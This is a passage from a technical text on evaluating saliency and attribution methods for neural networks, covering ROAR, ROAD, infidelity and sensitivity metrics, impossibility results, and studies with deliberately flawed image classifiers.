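Another problem with photographs is that a picture with half its pixels greyed out looks like nothing the network saw in training, so the network may fail whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they deleted a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs with 90 percent of the pixels missing got 63.53 percent right, so most of the information was still there, but the first network couldn't use it.

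### Remove and Retrain

Their remedy, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a network and make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scored 10 percent of pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each modified training set and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
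4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Do the same for a random ranking and for an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

Lower accuracy is better, since it means the map found pixels that a new network could not do without.

Hooker and colleagues ran this test with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They tested 18 estimators of importance. For each one they also made the reverse datasets, which keep only the top-scored pixels, for a total of 540 modified datasets. They trained five networks on each dataset, or 2,700 in all, which is more than most users could train.

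The table gives the accuracy on Food-101 after deleting 90 percent of the pixels. Accuracy was 84.54 percent for networks trained on the intact photographs, 68.37 percent after random deletion, and 69.58 percent after deletion based on the edge detector.

| Base method | Alone | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 78.36 | 83.14 | 8.34 | 15.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.87 | 82.90 | 27.81 | 25.15 |
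| Guided Backpropagation | 75.69 | 69.19 | 24.95 | 23.88 |

All three base methods did worse than random deletion. SmoothGrad made the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients even worse but improved Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than the other methods.

Results on the other datasets were similar. On ImageNet, the base methods left accuracy between 66.75 and 70.38 percent, compared with 63.53 for random deletion, while the squared and variance versions left it between 10.41 and 29.41. On Birdsnap, random deletion left accuracy at 38.12 percent, the base methods at 56 to 60, and the squared and variance versions at 5 to 16. Guided Backpropagation was the only base method to beat random deletion, and it did so narrowly and only for the first 10 percent of pixels.

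Each averaged map used 15 noisy copies, fewer than the 50 or so that Smilkov and colleagues favoured. Hooker and colleagues point out that the public SmoothGrad code squared the gradients by default, which the SmoothGrad paper never mentions. People who ran that code and people who implemented the published formula would both have called their method SmoothGrad, but the first version was among the best in the table and the second among the worst. The `magnitude` settings in PAIR's library and MONAI still cause this confusion.

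### How much of the result comes from the sign

Some of SmoothGrad's poor performance comes from how ROAR ranks the pixels. Suppose five pixels score 3, 1, 0, −1 and −3. Deleting the top 80 percent by signed score leaves the pixel with −3, which has as strong an effect as the pixel with 3, whereas deleting by absolute value leaves the pixel with 0. If strong negative gradients fall on the object as often as strong positive ones, a signed ranking always puts some of the object's pixels last.

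The results on the reverse datasets fit this explanation. On Food-101, the pixels ranked highest and lowest by SmoothGrad maps of the plain gradient were about equally useful. Networks given only the top 10 percent of pixels reached 83.30 percent accuracy, compared with 83.14 percent for networks given only the bottom 10 percent.

Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single map before sorting, which ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, moved all three base methods from worse than random to slightly better. So the signs of the values can explain why the base methods did worse than a random ranking, but not why averaging the squares over noisy copies did so much better than squaring one map. A fair comparison would also rank the finished SmoothGrad map by absolute value.

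The reverse datasets also favour a different method. Higher accuracy is better in this test, and with only the top 10 percent of pixels kept, SmoothGrad on the plain gradient reached 83.30 percent, compared with 73.05 percent for SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues give this version less weight because its results lie closer together, but a ten-point gap is still large, and it is in the opposite direction to the result that made the squared variants popular.

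### The retrained network is a different model

ROAR uses one network to estimate which pixels matter, then deletes those pixels and measures the accuracy of a second network trained on the altered images. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If it doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information. They recommend testing several levels of deletion, since accuracy should fall sharply once all the pixels carrying that information are gone.

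Hooker and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 16 features. All 16 contained a shared random disturbance, and only four also contained a signal about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 signal-free ones first, and removed features in that order. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone. They took this as evidence for retraining.

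But a linear model has a use for those 12 features, because it can subtract the disturbance they measure from the four that carry the signal. A smaller case shows what follows. Let $z$ be the signal, $\eta$ the disturbance, and the label whether $z$ is positive:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = -z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

Suppose the model computes $x_1 - x_3 = z$ and is always right. If $x_3$ is set to its average of 0, the model computes $z + \eta$ and is right only 75 percent of the time, assuming that $z$ and $\eta$ are independent and follow the same normal distribution around 0. A retrained model can compute $(x_1 - x_2)/2 = z$ instead and is always right again. ROAR would rate $x_3$ as unimportant because $z can be computed from the other inputs, even though the model that the user wanted to explain relies on $x_3$.

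ROAR is therefore better at showing where a dataset's images contain information about the labels than at showing how one trained network uses that information. That may suit a researcher studying the data, but someone debugging a network needs a test that doesn't retrain it, and such a test again has the problem of using images unlike those the network was trained on.

### What the shape of the deleted area gives away

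Another weakness of retraining is that the new network can learn from which pixels were removed. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR greys it out, and the new network can predict the side from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe the effect with mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the class, $m$ the mask that records which pixels were deleted, and $x'$ the image after filling in the deleted pixels, then

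$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid m) + I(C;m) - I(C;m \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third cancels the second if the network can't tell which pixels are missing. When every deleted pixel has the same fixed colour, the network can identify the missing pixels almost perfectly, so the third term is close to zero and cancels almost none of the second.

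The leak was large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from CIFAR-10 images, without the pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, it classified almost 80 percent of images correctly, compared with 84.5 percent for a network given the whole images. SmoothGrad may have done badly in ROAR partly because the outline of its top pixels is so informative.

Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have weights of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes 4/6 × 0.6 + 4/12 × 0.3 = 0.5. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averages.

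These images look more natural, so the original network handles them better. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the rankings of eight methods with and without retraining was 0.84, up from 0.15 with a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was unnecessary. Without retraining, testing Integrated Gradients took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

Hiding the holes also moved SmoothGrad from last place to first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the order from best to worst was Integrated Gradients alone, then Integrated Gradients with VarGrad, with SmoothGrad-Squared and with SmoothGrad. With the new filling and retraining, the order was SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients alone, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The squared and variance versions ranked below plain Integrated Gradients in both lists, so the big lead that Hooker and colleagues found doesn't appear on these small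 pictures, even under ROAR's own rules. On Guided Backpropagation, though, SmoothGrad-Squared was still among the best methods in ROAD.

### Blurry maps do better

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, started from two ways of deleting pixels that ignore the network completely. One deletes scattered random pixels and the other deletes a single random rectangle of the same total area. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, the retrained networks reached these accuracies:

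| Share deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

The rectangle looks like a far better explanation, although neither explains anything, because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing wing. A method whose top pixels form solid patches will therefore do well in ROAR largely regardless of where the patches are.

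Song and colleagues then blurred real maps slightly, or replaced each value in them with the largest one nearby. Neither step uses the network or the image, so by the data processing inequality from information theory, neither can add information about how the network works. If ROAR measured such information, these steps shouldn't improve its scores. Yet across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion, blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78. Taking the largest nearby value improved them in 74 and 76, respectively. Many of the individual differences were small, and Grad-CAM, whose maps are already blurry, showed no clear pattern.

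The maps included SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, each with 15 noisy copies. Without added blur, how much each mask varied between neighbouring pixels accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. This correlation doesn't establish that smoothness affects accuracy, since a method that finds whole objects will naturally have smoother masks. The blurring experiment is stronger evidence because it changed only the maps.

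All this weakens the case for the squared variants. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely spread pixels. This is probably because squares can't cancel, so neighbouring pixels on the same object all get high scores, whereas signed averages can change sign from one pixel to the next. If so, the squared variants would get credit in ROAR for the shape of their masks. VarGrad on Guided Backpropagation left 5.20 percent accuracy on Birdsnap after 90 percent deletion, and the random rectangle left 5.33 percent on CUB-200. The comparison is loose because the datasets and training differ, but it shows that accuracy can fall that low without any knowledge of the model.

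Shape is probably only part of the explanation. On Birdsnap, deleting just 10 percent of pixels with the squared and variance versions left accuracy at 39 to 43 percent, about 17 to 21 points lower than deleting random pixels. Deleting a rectangle of that size on CUB-200 left accuracy only about 10 points lower than deleting random pixels. These methods therefore seem to put their patches in useful places, at least for birds. On Food-101 and ImageNet, their lead over random pixels at 10 percent was never more than 3.4 points.

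A better control than random pixels would be a mask of the same shape in the wrong place, made by applying one image's mask to another image or by mirroring it. If the correct mask lowers accuracy much more than the misplaced one, the location matters. Because both masks have the same shape, the comparison is fair to blurry and speckled maps alike. Until someone runs this test on the squared variants, their ROAR scores are decent evidence that these methods find the object but weak evidence that they show what the network uses.

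### Infidelity

Captum includes two measures that need no retraining, both from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Infidelity checks whether a map predicts what happens to the output when the input changes. If $a(x)$ is the map and $u$ is a random change that the test subtracts from the input, then

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\big(u^T a(x) - (f(x) - f(x-u))\big)^2\Big]$$

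The first term is the drop in output that the map predicts, and the rest is the actual drop. A lower value is better.

The user has to choose which changes to make to the input, and that choice can decide which method scores best. The table uses the two-feature function at (2, 1). Infidelity is calculated from the effect per unit of change, so the Integrated Gradients attributions of 1 and 0.5 are divided by the features' distances from the baseline, 2 and 1.

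| Map | Setting both features to 0 | Lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$, (0.159, 0.5) | 0.465 | 0.00025 |
| Integrated Gradients per unit, (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.0025 |

For the large change, the plain gradient predicts a fall of 0.5, but the output falls by 1.5, so the squared error is 1. For the small change, the plain gradient's prediction is exactly right and Integrated Gradients is slightly off.

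Yeh and colleagues prove the general version of this. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the plain gradient is the best possible map. For a jump to a single baseline, any map whose attributions satisfy completeness is best, and for random subsets of features drawn in a particular way, the best map gives the Shapley values. So users have to choose their question on other grounds, and can then use infidelity to measure how well a map answers it.

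Captum's documentation suggests testing local attributions, which measure sensitivity, with real-valued changes to the input, and global attributions, which measure contribution, by either keeping or removing each feature. Using the wrong kind of change for an attribution gives meaningless results.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad also fit the formula poorly. Their maps have no signs, so they can predict a fall in the output when removing a feature raises it. Yeh and colleagues rescaled every map before comparing them, which fixes the units but doesn't restore the signs.

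Researchers also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They trained one network to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it. Sixteen people looked at maps and guessed whether the network had used the picture or the caption. They were right 47 percent of the time with the plain gradient, 50 percent with SmoothGrad and 53 percent with Integrated Gradients, about what they would get by chance. With a map designed to minimise infidelity for removing either the picture or the caption, they were right 88 percent of the time. The four methods ranked in the same order on infidelity, but the best map was designed around the question participants had to answer. A user who already knows which regions to compare can remove each one and look at the output, without making a pixel map.

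### Sensitivity, and why smoothing improves it

The other measure in Captum is called sensitivity, which is an unfortunate name because it has nothing to do with the sensitivity that a gradient measures, or with the Sensitivity axiom. It is the largest change in the *map* when the input moves by no more than $r$:

$$\text{max-sensitivity} = \max_{\|y-x\| \le r} \|a(y) - a(x)\|$$

A lower score is supposed to be better, because two nearly identical images should have similar explanations. Software can't try every nearby image, so it samples some and reports the largest change in the explanation that it finds. By default, Captum changes each input value by up to 0.02. The user has to adjust this limit to the input's scale, as with the noise level.

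Smoothing improves this measure almost automatically. In the two-feature function, the plain gradient for $x_1$ is 0 at $x_1 = 1.01$, just above the corner at 1, and 1 at $x_1 = 0.99$. Its max-sensitivity at $x_1 = 1.01$ is therefore 1 with $r = 0.02$. The SmoothGrad score with $\sigma = 1$ changes by at most 0.008 over the same distance. By this measure SmoothGrad is more than a hundred times better, even though the plain gradient correctly describes the function's corner.

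Yeh and colleagues prove that a smoothed map can't be more sensitive than the original method's average sensitivity over nearby inputs. The proof holds for any method, including one whose maps are wrong everywhere. They also acknowledge that a map that is the same for every input gets the best possible sensitivity score.

Their measurements on ImageNet fit this. SmoothGrad cut the plain gradient's max-sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59, while infidelity moved only from 0.25 to 0.24. For Guided Backpropagation, max-sensitivity fell from 1.09 to 0.41 and infidelity stayed at 0.15. On handwritten digits, smoothing improved both measures, and the plain gradient's infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84. As they increased the smoothing on the digits, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose.

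One sensible way to choose a noise level is to raise it until infidelity stops improving, ignoring any further gains in max-sensitivity. The chosen level applies only to the kind of change used in the infidelity test.

Much of the measured max-sensitivity of a Noise Tunnel map may be sampling error if the map is made from only a few noisy copies of the input. Running the test with a perturbation radius of 0 shows how much.

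### How far the tests agree with one another

Rong and colleagues ranked the same eight methods with many versions of the deletion test and computed the correlations between the rankings. The eight were Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each alone and with each of the three kinds of noise averaging.

| Tests compared | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR and simple deletion | 0.15 | 0.12 |
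| ROAR and ROAD | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| ROAR, deleting the highest or the lowest scores first | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ROAD, deleting the highest or the lowest scores first | 0.58 | −0.03 |

If the map is good, deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first should leave accuracy high. In ROAR, this order doesn't favour the same methods as deleting the highest-scoring pixels first, though one might expect it to. With ROAD the two orders agreed on CIFAR-10, which was one of the main arguments for it, but on the larger photographs of Food-101 they were again unrelated. Rong and colleagues explain that the methods scored so similarly on Food-101 that small differences could change their ranks. They add that the two orders may measure different abilities, since a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels and mediocre at finding important ones.

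They cite two earlier reports of such conflicts. By their account, a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found "alarmingly low agreement" among tests that don't retrain the model, and a 2021 study by Haug and colleagues found that results on tabular data also vary with the settings. Song and colleagues write that the choice of measure is still contentious, and cite a 2025 framework by Bora and colleagues for estimating how inconsistent the measures are.

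A method can also score well on one of Captum's two measures and badly on the other. Of the methods that Yeh and colleagues compared on ImageNet, the one designed to minimise infidelity had by far the lowest infidelity (0.04) but the highest max-sensitivity (1.33). Guided Backpropagation had lower infidelity than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, even though randomising the network's weights hardly changes its maps.

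With so many tests available, it would be easy to find one that favours almost any method. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics*, from a toolkit for evaluating explanations, lists 12 tests of faithfulness alone, including ROAD and infidelity. It is safest to choose a test that fits the question before seeing any results. To test contribution on a trained image classifier, a reasonable choice is ROAD without retraining on a few hundred images, in both orders, with random pixels and misplaced masks as controls. A method that can't beat its own misplaced masks isn't worth using on that model. If two methods both beat their misplaced masks but differ by only a point or two, the test hasn't shown that either is better.

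## What disagreement between methods means for trust in a map

Two maps of the same prediction can both pass a randomization test and a deletion test and still highlight different pixels. A sceptic could argue against trusting either of them:

1. Different methods give different maps of the same prediction.
2. Nobody knows the correct map, so nobody can check which one is right.
3. What the explanation highlights therefore depends on the analyst's choice of method.
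4. So a map on its own is weak evidence about the model.

The maps differ, though some conflicts disappear once both methods use the same baseline and enough noisy copies. Nobody knows the correct map, but users often don't need it. To find out whether the class score falls when a certain region is missing, they can remove the region and run the model again.

The analyst's freedom to choose a method after seeing the maps is a bigger problem. Suppose each of five methods independently has a 30 percent chance of highlighting a logo that the model ignores. An analyst who tries all five has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one map that highlights the logo. Choosing one method before seeing any maps keeps the chance at 30 percent.

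How much a single map proves depends on how often its method is wrong. Suppose a method highlights the logo in 90 percent of models that use it and 60 percent of models that don't. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model used the logo should raise that to only 27 percent after seeing the logo highlighted. If the method highlighted the logo in 5 percent of models that don't use it, the same map would raise the chance to 82 percent. So the sceptic's conclusion holds for a method with a high or unknown error rate. Measuring the error rate requires models whose flaws the tester already knows.

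### Eight methods as local approximations

The best reply to the sceptic is that the methods answer different questions, so two conflicting maps can both be right. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, make this precise for eight methods. Each method in effect fits a linear model $g$ to the network $f$ near the input $x_0$, and the weights of $g$ are the attributions:

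$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ there.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise around the input, shrinking towards zero | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise of a fixed size | Gradient |
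| C-LIME | The same noise as SmoothGrad | Output |
| Integrated Gradients | The straight line from zero to the input | Gradient |
| Input times Gradient | The end of that line, next to the input | Gradient |
| LIME | Copies with some features set to zero, with nearer copies counting more | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Copies with some features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | Copies that switch one feature at a time | Output |

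The two-feature function shows why the neighbourhood matters. With $x_2$ held at 1, the output is 0.5 at $x_1 = 0$ and 1.5 at both $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$. The plain gradient at $x_1 = 2$ gives a flat line, which is correct down to $x_1 = 1$ but too high by 1 at $x_1 = 0$. Integrated Gradients gives a line with slope 0.5, which is correct at 0 and 2 but too low by 0.5 at 1. Every straight line misses at least one of the three points by 0.25 or more.

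Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no free lunch theorem. If an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\, \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear models. This is the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve. If the network is itself linear, it is zero and the theorem rules out nothing.

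The theorem is of limited use for choosing a method, because the neighbourhood where a method does badly may contain only inputs that the user doesn't care about, and another method may do no better there. Han and colleagues' experiment is more useful. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and then changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly affect the prediction. Each group of methods did best on the kind of change that defines its neighbourhood. When they set the features to zero, Integrated Gradients, Input times Gradient, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

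For continuous data, they recommend methods that recover the weights of a linear model, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Integrated Gradients and Input times Gradient return each weight multiplied by its input. But this criterion assumes that the user wants the weights, and anyone explaining where the 115,000 dollars in the investment forecast came from needs the weights times the inputs. The framework also leaves out Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, so it can't explain disagreements involving them.

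The sceptic can still answer that users seldom know what a map measures. A heatmap doesn't show its baseline or neighbourhood, and many practitioners surveyed by Krishna and colleagues chose between conflicting explanations by familiarity or intuition. Researchers can misread the scores too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Such values can also come from effects that cancel out. Reporting the neighbourhood and baseline with every map, as Sarpong and Commey propose, would help readers who know how those choices affect it.

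### What Integrated Gradients can't tell you about small changes

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone who sees only the attributions for one input can tell how the model's output would change if a feature changed, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the predicted risk. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

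The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question.** A black image usually does.
- **The model could be any of a rich set of functions.** The set has to include functions that behave in the way the user is asking about near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Three models with a single feature illustrate the proof. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know the effect of changes of up to 0.1. Each model is linear between the points in the table.

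| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −4 |

Models A and B get the same attribution, but raising the feature raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Models A and C respond identically to small changes in the feature, but their attributions have opposite signs. With only one feature, completeness makes its attribution equal to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so changing the model near the baseline can produce any attribution. Averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies doesn't prevent this, because the model's output at the baseline still shifts the average.

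Now suppose the user has some rule for deciding between two descriptions of the model, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attributions. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the rule correctly identifies a rising model and $p_2$ the probability that it correctly identifies a falling one, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

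Bilodeau and colleagues offer two answers to the objection that this is a worst case and that training may rarely produce models like B and C. They prove that for simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time for a certain range of baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict which way the output would move and which features it was most sensitive to. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat chance.

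The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because a method could fail this test and still find the right region. The test used a sample of ten individual pixels at a time, and one pixel rarely matters much to a classifier.

The theorem doesn't apply to small enough changes, for which the plain gradient always identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature. It also doesn't apply to linear models, where any of these methods is safe to use. And it doesn't rule out using Integrated Gradients to measure contribution compared with a baseline, although the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows that the score isn't the effect of removing one feature.

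When methods disagree, the most useful response is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark that covers ten pixels. If the model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with no false alarms, more than 90 percent of models whose output changes by over 1 percent when those pixels change by 5 percent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach suits a user who already suspects a particular region.

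*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks that explain their own predictions, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption. It proves that when a group of features is correlated, separate scores for each feature can't describe even some extremely simple functions, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so this is another reason to compare regions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that an explanation of one prediction by a complex model provides no tangible information about the model unless the user also knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. That is a strong claim, but it fits the three models above, where a user who knew that the model was a straight line could rule out B and C.

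### Models with planted flaws

Theory can't supply a method's error rate on real networks. Julius Adebayo, who led the work on randomization tests, later ran two studies that measure something close to it by training networks with deliberately planted flaws.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified 97 percent of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them, which shows that it had learned to use the background. A good saliency map for this network should therefore highlight the background.

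Most of the 15 methods did this. Thirteen had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70 with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background, while random maps scored almost zero. The exceptions were VarGrad (0.075) and a version of SmoothGrad (0.063) that squares the finished average, unlike SmoothGrad-Squared. Squaring makes a map sparse, so it can't look like an evenly lit background even if its few bright pixels are in the right place. The two methods scored 0.98 and 0.89 on a more lenient comparison, but that comparison used each method's own map of the empty background as part of the correct answer.

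The maps did not help identify mislabelled training images. The researchers flipped 10 percent of the labels and compared the map for a mislabelled image with the map from a network that had learned its correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a user would see nearly the same map in both cases.

Fifty-four people, acting as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, rated models from 1 (definitely don't sell) to 5 (definitely sell). They saw the models' predictions along with maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. A sound model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3, respectively, and a flawed model that relied on backgrounds received 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said the flawed model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly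 because the predicted labels were wrong.

These participants could see a map highlight a whole background. The second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), used subtler flaws and checked for false alarms. The researchers took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital's text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images. To confirm that a network had learned the flaw, they added the tag to images without it and counted how many the network then assigned to the tagged class. They called a network flawed if more than 85 percent moved to that class and sound if fewer than 10 percent did.

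The table gives the average SSIM for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks' maps of an untagged image, with each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

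All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also partly highlighted it when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the two networks' scores were close, and the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more in the network that ignored it (0.76) than in the one that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network relied on it. The methods may have highlighted the ignored tag because printed letters have sharp edges, which even untrained networks tend to pick out.

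A saliency map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag. Three of the methods gave rather different maps for the two networks on untagged images, but a user with only the flawed network would have no second map for comparison. All four methods also did poorly on the blurred background. A saliency map shows where something is, and blur has no outline to highlight.

In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants again rated models from 1 to 5. People who saw only the predictions gave the flawed model a 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible flaws, so the maps made participants more doubtful but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept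 the user defines with example images.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution maps can confirm a visible flaw that the user already suspects, if the image contains the flaw and the map explains the class linked to it. The false alarms suggest that even this confirmation needs another check. Adebayo and colleagues are pessimistic about unknown flaws, but *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal such flaws, and its subtitle claims that some explanations may be effective.

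### When the person explaining has a stake

A developer debugging a network wants the most informative map, but a bank explaining why it refused a loan has a reason to prefer an explanation that the customer can't contest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the first setting cooperative and the second adversarial, and argue that explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for adversarial settings.

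Without tampering with anything, the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and, for some methods, the reference data. It can also choose among equally accurate models with different decision boundaries. To show how much the choice of method alone can matter, Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one prediction from a table of personal data with 12 features. One version of SHAP gave the first feature a large share of the credit, whereas DiCE, a method based on finding changes that would reverse the decision, ranked the ninth feature highest.

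Their examples all use tabular data, but a company selling a medical image classifier has the same freedom and can also choose the baseline, noise level and colour scale. Disagreement between methods remains a problem here even if they measure different things, because the company chooses which of those things to measure.

An outside examiner could specify the explanation method in advance. Bordt and colleagues think it is usually better to test the decisions directly, since an examiner with enough access to verify an explanation no longer needs it. For example, an examiner can check whether a bank's model penalises a postcode by submitting the same application with different postcodes. According to the 2025 paper on informative explanations, it is hard to imagine that current methods for explaining single decisions could be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act.

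### Averaging the maps or training for agreement

Averaging several methods looks like a way to avoid choosing. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite three papers that combine explanations and report gains in measures such as stability and agreement. Averaging works if the methods estimate the same quantity and make different mistakes. If $k$ maps have errors with variance $s^2$ and the errors of any two maps have correlation $r$, the variance of the average's error is

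$$s^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

Averaging four maps cuts the error variance to a quarter if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 85 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Gradient methods share many errors, such as giving black pixels no score when the baseline is black, so averaging their maps may help little.

Averaging maps from two methods that measure different things can give a ranking that is wrong for both. In the two-feature function at (2, 1), the plain gradient gives (0, 0.5), which ranks $x_2$ first for sensitivity, and Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0.5), which ranks $x_1$ first for contribution. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), a tie. It makes more sense to average Integrated Gradients maps over several baselines, because that average at least has a clear meaning.

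Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead. During training they minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{prediction error} + \lambda\times\text{disagreement}$$

where the disagreement is high when the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients maps have a low correlation. With $\lambda = 0.5$, other pairs of methods agreed more too. On the Californian house prices, for example, the pairwise rank agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56 to 79 percent. The price was some accuracy, less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity prices, and the networks still beat a linear model on all three tables they tried.

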